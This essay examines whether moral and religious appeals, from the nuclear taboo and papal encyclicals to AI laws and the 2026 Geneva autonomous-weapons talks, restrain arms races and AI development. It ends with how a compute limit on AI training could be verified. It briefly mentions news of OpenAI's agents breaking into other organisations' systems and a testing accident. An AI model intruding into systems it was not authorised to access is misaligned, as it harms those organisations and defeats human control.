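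Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to regard using nuclear weapons as something a civilised country does not do. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his permission. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, noted that Truman disliked the idea of killing "all those kids". By 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state were complaining about the taboo and wanted to destroy it. They evidently did not share it, but they saw it as an obstacle. On Tannenwald's account, protest helped build the taboo, which then restrained leaders who had never listened to protesters.

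Realists, who explain what states do by power and security, think fear of retaliation was enough to prevent nuclear war. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 review essay, calls this the main rival to the moral explanation. Retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. It explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, where its opponents had none, although they had Soviet support. Realists can also point to practical reasons for restraint. In Korea, American commanders had few good targets and wanted to save a small stockpile for a war in Europe. Colin Powell, the top American general in the 1991 Gulf War, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. He wrote in his memoirs that the results removed any doubt he had that the weapons were impractical on a battlefield.

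These explanations are hard to separate using history alone, because a president who thinks a nuclear strike would be wrong, useless and dangerous does not need to decide which reason is the real one. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments.

### Would Americans approve of another Hiroshima?

American approval of the atomic bombings fell from 85 percent in August 1945 to 46 percent in 2015, according to *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre on security. The share who wished the United States had quickly dropped many more bombs fell from 22.7 percent to 2.9 percent. These changes may reflect a growing taboo on using nuclear weapons, but people can regret an old attack on a country that is now an ally and still approve of a new one.

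*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) describes an experiment that put Americans in something like Truman's position. In July 2015, a representative sample read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades and loses 10,000 soldiers before the fighting stalls. The president can order a march on Tehran, in which 20,000 more Americans would die, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering.

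The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) reports on a survey in which different groups read about different strikes. When a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 55.6 percent preferred it to continuing the invasion. When it would kill 2 million, 47.7 percent still did. When a conventional strike would kill 100,000, 67 percent preferred it. At 100,000 deaths, support was therefore about 11 points lower for the nuclear strike, but most people were willing to kill civilians with either weapon. In each group that read about a nuclear strike, about 59 percent said they would support a president who ordered it, including some who would have chosen differently themselves.

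In another version of the survey, Iran would surrender if its supreme leader could stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, notes that 41.1 percent chose this deal, while 40.3 percent still preferred the nuclear strike. Those who preferred the strike cannot have wanted only to save American soldiers, since the deal would have saved them too.

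The results depend heavily on the choices offered. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated part of the experiment and reached a more hopeful conclusion. When asked an open question, most people rejected both the invasion and the bombing of a city, and suggested negotiation, withdrawal or attacks on military targets, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*. Over 80 percent agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. People first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve the strike.

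*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a larger rerun with 2,957 Americans in 2024. About 70 percent of preferences were for continuing the ground war. That is not good evidence of a change since 2015, because most versions put fewer soldiers at risk and the participants came from a paid online panel. Comparisons within the study are more informative. Support for killing 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8 percent when the story gave no figure for American deaths to 50 percent when it predicted 40,000. Among people first shown only the strike that would kill 2 million, support for using nuclear weapons rose from 27.6 to 40 percent once the researchers added the smaller strike, which one participant called "kind of like a bargain".

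Moral arguments also have to persuade people who hear the other side. In a 2025 study, summarised in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino paired arguments against a nuclear strike with arguments for it. Legal and moral arguments had small effects. A warning that an American strike would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons reduced support for a strike, even after people heard the other side. This warning is close to the one Szilard gave Truman about the nation that "sets the precedent". The counterarguments probably explain much of the difference from Carpenter and Montgomery's result, since their study didn't include any.

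Surveys of the public do not directly test Tannenwald's theory, which is mostly about leaders, but leaders pay attention to voters. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment in which public support made British parliamentarians and American and British government employees more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons against a country that had none. Public opinion can therefore weaken restraint as well as strengthen it, and voters might support a president who wanted to use the bomb after heavy losses.

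### Testing, use and building

Most of the treaties that limited Soviet and American weapons are no longer in force. New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 with no replacement (Echo Group, *46% say NATO's rebuke of Russia and China won't change a thing*, 2026). Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty on medium-range missiles, the result the freeze movement had the best claim to, ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Larkin and Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, add that precise new weapons are changing how deterrence works. The world still has only about 12,000 warheads, down from a peak of 70,000 in 1986, but most of that fall came as the Cold War ended and the rivalry eased.

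The ban on atmospheric tests has lasted much better. It suited a moral campaign because fallout harmed the testing country's own children, other countries could detect a violation from far away, and weapons laboratories could keep testing underground. Governments adopted a complete test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would start testing nuclear weapons again, though his energy secretary said the tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

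Moral appeals probably helped discourage the use of nuclear weapons, but it is impossible to say how much. A president can decide not to drop a bomb without knowing what the other side will do next, and public revulsion adds to the reasons for holding back. That revulsion seems to have worked mainly when a strike was already risky or of doubtful value, so nobody knows how well it would restrain a president when a strike looked useful.

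Moral appeals did least to stop states from building nuclear weapons, because a government that refuses to build them still faces whatever its rival builds. Truman asked only whether the Russians could do it. Most exceptions involved countries outside the main rivalry or particular weapons within it. Sweden had a nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s. Opposition that began among women in the governing party helped to delay a decision until the government gave up the idea, though Sweden also expected some American protection. In 1978, after European protests, President Jimmy Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, which kills more by radiation than by blast. Reagan approved production three years later.

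The Mormon Church can claim part of the credit for stopping one missile deployment plan. In May 1981 its leaders publicly opposed a plan to move 200 MX nuclear missiles among thousands of shelters in Utah and Nevada. The plan was also expensive, and ranchers and both states' senators objected to it. Reagan cancelled it that October and later put 50 of the missiles into existing silos in Wyoming.

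## Do religious appeals change what people believe and governments do?

A religious appeal can influence policy by changing what voters think or by persuading people with power, such as legislators and engineers. The Catholic Church can also reach governments through the Holy See's diplomats. Researchers have studied public opinion far more carefully than the other two routes, mostly by surveying Americans before and after the release of a well-publicised Church document.

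### The bishops' letter of 1983

In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops applied two old rules about war to nuclear weapons. Armies must not attack civilians deliberately, and the harm they do must not be out of proportion to the good they achieve. The bishops concluded that no government may destroy a city, even in retaliation. They could not imagine a situation that would justify using nuclear weapons first, and they doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited.

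This made deterrence hard to defend, because a country deters an attack by threatening to do terrible things in return. The bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditional moral acceptance". A government could keep nuclear weapons for the time being if it didn't intend to use them indiscriminately or disproportionately, and if it was seriously pursuing disarmament. The bishops also recommended that both superpowers halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons under agreements each could verify. But they said that specific recommendations like this one did not bind a Catholic's conscience in the way the moral principles did.

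Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, looked for the letter's effect in the General Social Survey, which asks a fresh sample of Americans many of the same questions each time. He found that the share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on the military rose by about 20 percentage points between 1983 and 1984.

That is a huge change for one year, but it is based on few people. NORC's *Americans View The Military* gives the survey's usual size as about 1,500 interviews, and in 1984 only a third of the sample heard the original question. If a quarter of those people were Catholic, Greeley's 1984 figure comes from roughly 125 Catholics. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rise could then be anywhere from about 10 points to about 30.

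Kenneth Wald (1992), in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, re-examined the evidence and called the reaction to the bishops' letter "sharp but short-lived". In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were only 5 points more likely than Protestants to say that the country spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter. Wald noted that the question covered all military spending, while the bishops were mainly concerned with nuclear weapons. Two other researchers had found a clear difference between Catholics and Protestants only when the question used its original wording, and suspected that the wording had produced the difference. Wald argued instead that the original question was more precise.

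Wald still judged the letter "relatively successful", considering how little its intended audience heard about it. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 percent of parishioners learned of it from the pulpit. Four years after it was published, fewer than a third of Catholics said they knew of it. In 1989, 28 percent of Catholics had heard their pastor talk about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70 percent had heard about abortion, homelessness or sexual behaviour. The letter did best among Catholics with strong ties to the Church, who had historically been more nationalistic than other Catholics. But the studies he reviewed suggested that people were no more likely to accept the message when they knew it came from bishops.

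Many Catholics also agreed with the bishops before they wrote their letter. In U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988), Jim Castelli says that 70 to 84 percent of Catholics supported a nuclear freeze in Gallup polls between 1982 and 1984. He credits the letter for the 92 percent support found in a University of Notre Dame study. However, that study surveyed registered parishioners, who are more involved in the Church than the average Catholic, so part of the difference may come from whom each poll surveyed.

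### The "Francis effect"

Pope Francis's *Laudato Si'*, published on 18 June 2015, presented action on climate change as a moral duty. Researchers had more warning this time, and some interviewed the same people before and after the encyclical came out.

Edward Maibach and colleagues surveyed a panel of Americans in the spring and again in early October for George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015). The panel had 905 people, including 222 Catholics, according to Commonweal. The share of Catholics who thought global warming was happening rose from 64 to 74 percent, according to Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*, while the share of all Americans rose from 62 to 66 percent. That implies a rise of only about 2 points among non-Catholics. The researchers concluded that the pope's teachings had contributed to the change.

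A panel like this shows that people changed their minds but not why. Francis also visited the United States that September and spoke to the United Nations, so the encyclical was only part of what Americans heard from him. Maibach and colleagues therefore asked people directly about the pope's influence. Of the Catholics, 35 percent said he had influenced their views on global warming, but Religion News Service (2015) reports that only 6 percent said "a lot", while 6 percent said "some" and 23 percent "a little". According to Climate Access, only one American in twenty said they had changed their opinion on global warming over the past year. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, so these answers could overstate or understate the pope's effect.

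In a different survey, 15 percent of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced about global warming, and 3 percent said it had made them less convinced. The figures for Catholics were almost the same, according to the National Catholic Reporter. If Catholics had changed their minds out of deference to the pope, their views should have shifted more than everyone else's, as they did in Maibach's panel but not in this survey. Brookings notes that one of the institutions behind the survey also named drought as a cause of the general rise in belief.

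Neither survey can show how long the effect lasted, since Maibach's second round came less than four months after the encyclical. An early YouGov poll found that the encyclical had moved opinion about as much as a report on global temperatures by two US government agencies had that January, and the effect of that report soon disappeared.

### Hearing the pope and trusting him less

As in 1983, the message did not reach most people. In July 2015, NORC (2015) polled 1,030 adults and found that 31 percent had heard of the encyclical. Among Catholics, the figure was only 40 percent.

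In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) used telephone interviews with 1,381 people in the week before the pope's encyclical on climate change and 1,374 people two weeks after it. They found no broad effect on concern about climate change. Liberals who knew about the encyclical were more concerned than other liberals, but conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives. The pattern was the same among Catholics.

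Conservative Catholics faced a conflict between their pope and their political allies. Those who had heard of the encyclical rated Francis as less credible on climate change than those who hadn't did. Some Catholic politicians had already shown them how to reject his message without rejecting him. Jeb Bush, then running for president, said he didn't get economic policy from his pope, and former senator Rick Santorum wanted to leave science to scientists.

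The evidence that the encyclical backfired is weak. The differences were small, and people with strong opinions about climate change may have been more likely to notice news about it. Li and colleagues tested this by interviewing 602 people twice. The 175 who first heard of the encyclical between interviews did not become significantly more polarised about climate change, but that group was too small to rule out a modest effect. The finding about credibility held up better, since people in the panel again seemed to adjust their trust in Francis to fit their politics.

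Experiments avoid the problem that people choose which news they follow, because researchers decide at random who sees the pope. In one survey experiment, brief exposure to Pope Francis made Americans more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. But an answer given a few minutes later is weak evidence of how someone will vote the next year, and a person can call something a moral issue without supporting any particular law on it.

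### Polls after *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV's encyclical on AI attracted attention. Associated Press' *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026) reports that an Instagram account with more than 3 million followers posted a video of his call to "disarm" AI with the caption "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". There is less evidence that the encyclical changed minds. There seems to be no published figure yet for how many people have heard of it, and no good comparison of Catholics' views with those of other Americans before and after it.

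The closest evidence on whether religious appeals change beliefs is an Economist/YouGov survey from 29 May to 1 June 2026, described in Catholic Review. It found that 65 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 61 percent agreed with a statement about AI attributed to Pope Leo. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a law to slow it down, especially if China doesn't slow down too. Putting a popular pope's name on a statement can also raise agreement with it.

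Americans were worried about AI before Leo wrote. In an Elon University survey of 1,005 adults released the previous September, more than half expected AI to do more harm than good over the next ten years to human capacities such as empathy and deep thinking (cited in Weirton Daily Times, 2026). In March 2026, ACS Technologies, which sells software to churches, surveyed 1,500 Americans, 21 percent of them Catholic. According to its report, *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026), many of the Catholics already believed that AI should serve people rather than replace them. Like the bishops in 1983, Leo may be telling Catholics something most of them already thought.

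That March survey could serve as a weak baseline. It included about 315 Catholics, so if the company repeated it with the same number, a shift of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) draws on 1,848 Catholics, enough to detect a shift of about 5 points between two surveys of that size. To separate the encyclical's effect from other influences, pollsters would have to ask the same people about slowing AI before and after 25 May, and ask whether they had heard of the encyclical, but it is too late to start such a survey now. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*, reports that by September several polls had found voters concerned about AI, though more concerned about the economy. By then voters had also had a summer of news about OpenAI's agents breaking into other organisations' systems.

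Li's findings suggest that politics will influence how Catholics respond to Leo. He has one advantage over Francis, because worry about AI still crosses party lines, whereas Americans had been divided by party over climate change for years before 2015. He is also popular. In the Pew survey, 78 percent of US Catholics viewed him favourably, down from 84 percent a year earlier. But President Trump has criticised Leo and calls warnings of an AI catastrophe a hoax. If opposition to AI regulation becomes part of being a Republican, conservative Catholics may still approve of Leo as pope but decide that he doesn't understand AI.

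### Officials, legislators and company staff

An appeal can matter even if public opinion hardly moves, because a few people make most of the decisions. The best evidence of influence on them would be a private record, such as a diary or memo, in which one of them gave the appeal as a reason for changing position. If Catholic legislators changed their votes after an encyclical and non-Catholic colleagues from the same party and similar districts did not, the encyclical would also be a likely cause.

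The Reagan administration took the bishops seriously. In 1982, while they were still debating a draft, National Security Adviser William Clark, a Catholic, defended the government's policy in an open letter to Joseph Bernardin, the archbishop in charge of the draft. Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* reports that the administration feared the bishops would strengthen the peace movement and build pressure for one-sided disarmament. But Clark wrote to persuade the bishops, and his letter isn't evidence that they changed his views.

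In 1988, shortly after Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty on medium-range missiles, U.S. Catholic went further and suggested that the bishops may have inspired political leaders to return to the bargaining table. The letter did come before the treaty, and the treaty did some of what the letter asked. But the talks had begun in November 1981, a year and a half before the letter. Soviet negotiators walked out six months after it appeared and returned only in 1985. By then, on Wald's evidence, the shift in Catholic opinion had faded. Fear of nuclear war in the early 1980s could also have caused both the letter and the pressure on Reagan to negotiate, so the two would have appeared together even if no official had read the letter. To show that the letter mattered, a historian would have to find a decision in the negotiations that would probably have gone differently without it.

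The same problem affects any claim about Leo's influence on the AI industry. Three months after the encyclical, McLellan (2026) reported in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that it was gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. An endorsement is weak evidence of persuasion, because people tend to endorse what they already believe. Stronger evidence would be the congressman sponsoring a bill he had previously opposed, or engineers citing the encyclical when they refused a project. No such case seems to have become public.

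The Vatican has also met privately with technology leaders for years, in a series of conferences called the Minerva Dialogues, so outsiders can't tell who persuaded whom. In DT Next's *The story of Pope Leo’s ‘landmark’ text on AI technology*, a member of the panel that launched the encyclical recalls that some people welcomed Anthropic's place on it as a sign of serious engagement, while others feared "corporate capture". That fear is reasonable, since a company can gain respectability from standing beside a pope without changing anything it does.

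### The Holy See as a mediator

Diplomatic influence can be easier to trace than a change in public opinion because governments leave records. If other states adopt a clause the Holy See proposed, or two governments accept its mediation, historians can follow its role step by step.

The clearest case is a territorial dispute between Argentina and Chile, which were about to go to war in December 1978 over islands in the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. Argentina had already sent forces towards the islands when John Paul II offered to send an envoy. Argentina called off the attack, and in January 1979 both governments formally asked the pope to mediate. They signed a treaty at the Vatican in 1984. The timing, the written request and the Holy See's own proposals make it hard to explain the outcome without the pope.

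Even there, the pope's influence had limits. Both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic, and both wanted to avoid a war over a few small islands. Argentina still rejected the pope's first proposal and signed a treaty only after losing the Falklands War and replacing its military government with an elected one.

There is no comparable record for AI. Neither the United States nor China has asked the Holy See to mediate. The Chinese government disputes the pope's right to choose China's bishops, so it is unlikely to accept papal mediation the way Argentina and Chile did.

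## Can states escape the race that companies cannot?

A legislature can order every competitor in its territory to hold back at the same time. If the law makes all developers test a model for two months before selling it, none of them loses customers by being careful. But this works only if the law limits the dangerous conduct itself and reaches every serious competitor. Most laws on frontier AI mainly require companies to disclose their practices rather than change them, and no legislature has authority over both the United States and China.

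### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

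The fine alone would not end the race in the two-firm example. A firm that raced alone there won 90 of a market worth 100, so a fine of 3 percent of its revenue would be 2.7, well short of the penalty of more than 24 needed to make holding back worthwhile. An order to withdraw the product from the European market is a much bigger threat. If Europe accounted for a quarter of sales, losing it would cost the firm 22.5. But the order would also take the product away from European hospitals and businesses that rely on it, so the Commission would probably hesitate to issue it.

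The Act covers development less fully. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it would cover an accident during testing like OpenAI's in July. A 2025 code of practice goes further. Developers that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it did under the Seoul commitments, though a regulator now reads them.

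California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This gives a voluntary commitment legal force, but a company can still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic was still able to drop its promise to pause.

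New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, which is about half an hour's revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The legislature's original bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban. Illinois requires audits, so an auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, which the public mostly can't do, but a company with a lax framework can still pass.

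The state laws therefore do little to remove the commercial penalty for slowing down. They could still make a later limit possible, because a legislature that wants to cap the pace of development needs to know the current pace and how often things go wrong.

### Washington

A federal law could bind every American developer, but the federal government has put more effort into restraining state regulators than into replacing them. Evangelical leaders had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Another of Trump's orders that month, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of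 weapons talks*), did not change any company's duties.

The administration also buys AI and wants it quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the armed forces a strategy for speeding up their use of AI, writing that they must "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into planning and experiments. Crux (2026), a Catholic news site, contrasted the strategy with the Holy See's renewed call for a moratorium on AI weapons. A government that wants these weapons sooner has little reason to accept an international rule that would delay them.

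### The appeals before Geneva

The clearest recent test of whether states will bind one another was the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The CCW is the 1980 agreement under which governments banned blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and the Holy See, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

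In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026 and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting people on their own. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

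Leo XIV was partly responding to the idea of a race when he appealed on 30 October for steps towards a ban. He said that people who see AI only as a race to be won risk looking only at the finish line and forgetting those left behind, according to Europa Press' *El Papa León XIV pide a los Estados "pasos concretos"*.

The Holy See then put its case in a form that diplomats could use. Its position paper of 19 November, which Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, quotes, called for a legally binding agreement and for a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons in the meantime. The longer summary in RIIAL's *Santa Sede* sets out the reasoning:

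- Obeying the laws of war is necessary but not enough, because those laws don't settle whether anyone may hand a lethal decision to a machine in the first place.
- Conduct that no treaty forbids can still violate the "public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens clause, which governments put into the Hague convention on land war in 1899 to protect people in cases the written rules did not foresee.
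- Judging whether an attack is proportionate takes good faith and prudence, which machines don't have.
- Human control counts only if a person has a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse it. If events move too fast for that, supervision is merely nominal.
- Designers, trainers, commanders and users must all answer for what a system does, and records of its operation should make that possible.

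The point about speed is the most demanding, because it would also apply to weapons that formally leave the decision to a person. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*, says the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Many officers can share the work, so the figure doesn't prove that nobody had time to think, but it shows why a person's approval is weak evidence that they considered a strike carefully.

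### How much support there was

On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five that voted against it. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

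This majority is large but not new. The committee's first resolution on these weapons, in 2023, won 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. The full UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 to 6. Three years of appeals have barely changed the number in favour, although the 2026 text asked for more than the first one. The United States, which has the largest defence budget, has since moved into opposition.

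American policy on military AI in general has changed in the same way. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying it might lead towards global governance of the field. In opposing it, the government acted on a fear that Peter Thiel shares.

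Governments had also made progress on substance. On 4 September, a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations transcript). An earlier draft, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", but governments can agree on the word "appropriate" while meaning different things by it. Turkey said for the record that such references created no new legal standard and that the experts' work must not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript.

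### One word in Geneva

Russia stopped the conference on its first morning by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Most of the bargaining then happened in private.

Three proposals had been under discussion since October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired one of the conference's committees, proposed allowing two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text (Excélsior, *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*).

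*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how Schialer's version lost its force in stages. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so he isn't a neutral observer.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate, and complete a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
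| Friday 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday 21 November, by the end | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A protocol to the convention binds the states that join it, but an "instrument" may be a treaty or a set of recommendations. The 2:00 version had already left the legal status open, but Russia reportedly rejected it because it still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates told Løvold that the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions allowing it to accept any negotiations.

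A News explains that under the final text, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form for the instrument. The parties would also have to accept that recommendation by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each use the same veto again.

The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Accounts of the other military powers' positions conflict. Antena 3 counts European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as supportive of or open to a new protocol, but also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of a binding one. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for words that everyone could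 accept. Compromise was easier for the Americans because the result came close to what they had proposed in October.

A News reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding agreement was "still open; it's not closed". She said states at least had a mandate to work out an instrument within two years. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy". By 2028 more armies will own these weapons and have built their tactics around them.

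The objectors have an argument, since the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, and a government that expects to fight Russia may fear a treaty that it would obey and Russia would not. But that fear is a reason to demand inspections or the right to withdraw. States usually settle such terms in negotiations, and Russia refused to begin them.

### Going around the veto

The Holy See has the same veto as Russia, but a veto only helps a party that wants to block a rule. States that want a rule need a procedure that no single party can veto. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, pointed to an article of the convention that lets a majority of the parties, currently 65, call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. It counted 66 parties that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Under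 the convention, however, states must adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention itself, by consensus, so a single party might still be able to veto the final protocol.

The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, or a group of willing governments could write a treaty themselves, as they did for landmines. Such a treaty could be strict, but it would bind mainly states that have few autonomous weapons. A country that joined while facing Russia would be in much the same position as a company that pauses alone, and Finland has already left the landmine treaty for that reason. The treaty might still make the weapons harder to justify in public and discourage exports.

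### Washington and Beijing

Frontier AI differs from drones because Russia has no leading developer, and an agreement to slow the most capable models would depend much more on the United States and China than on getting 128 states to sign. The Geneva talks are therefore weak evidence about whether those two countries could agree.

China has shown that it can regulate its own companies. Since August 2023, developers whose chatbots could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public, while American developers need no such licence. But the Chinese rules largely concern the content that chatbots produce, and they exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore do more to protect the Communist Party than to prevent a loss of control over AI.

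China has avoided a firm commitment to restrict autonomous weapons. Excélsior quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, as saying that China supports a binding instrument on them "when conditions have matured". In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It has since defined the unacceptable ones narrowly, for instance as machines that nobody can switch off, which few armies would want.

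The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader wanted to hand over that decision, so the promise required little of them, but it was a limit on military AI that both could state publicly. In December 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, with six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed. It covered communications and warning systems as well as the final decision, so the US vote didn't contradict the promise to Xi, but it did show how little further Washington was willing to go.

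The dialogue has continued under Trump. Antena 3 reports that, according to American diplomats, he and Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons in the week of the Geneva conference. Washington still would not accept a binding treaty. Talks between leaders can prevent misunderstandings in a crisis, but they don't let either side check what the other is building.

### What inspectors would have to see

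Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which is the main reason to think outsiders could verify an agreement. Suppose two countries agreed that nobody would use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. An Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. Reaching the limit would take 30,000 of them about three months and draw around 40 megawatts, as much as roughly 30,000 American homes. It's hard to hide a data centre that size from satellites and power companies, though newer chips need less space for the same work.

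Inspectors who find a data centre still can't tell from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and they would check whether the snapshots fit that record. Inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory, so that a developer couldn't train a second model on chips nobody knew about.

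| What to observe | Possible now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and customs records; visits to the few advanced factories | A reliable register of who has them; a way to find smuggled chips |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits by invitation | Proof of what the chips are computing |
| Training runs | Company records, staff interviews, whistleblowers | Tamper-proof snapshots that don't reveal trade secrets |
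| AI used for AI research | Evaluators inside a cooperative company | Almost everything between rival states |

Smuggling is already a serious gap in enforcement. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could complete four forbidden training runs at once. Better algorithms also let developers get the same capability with less computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

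The restraint that Dario Amodei most wants, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, is the hardest to verify. Inspectors would need to know how a company uses its models internally, which satellite images and chip counts cannot reveal. METR's employees can see some of this at Anthropic, but it is hard to imagine China and the United States giving each other's inspectors similar access.

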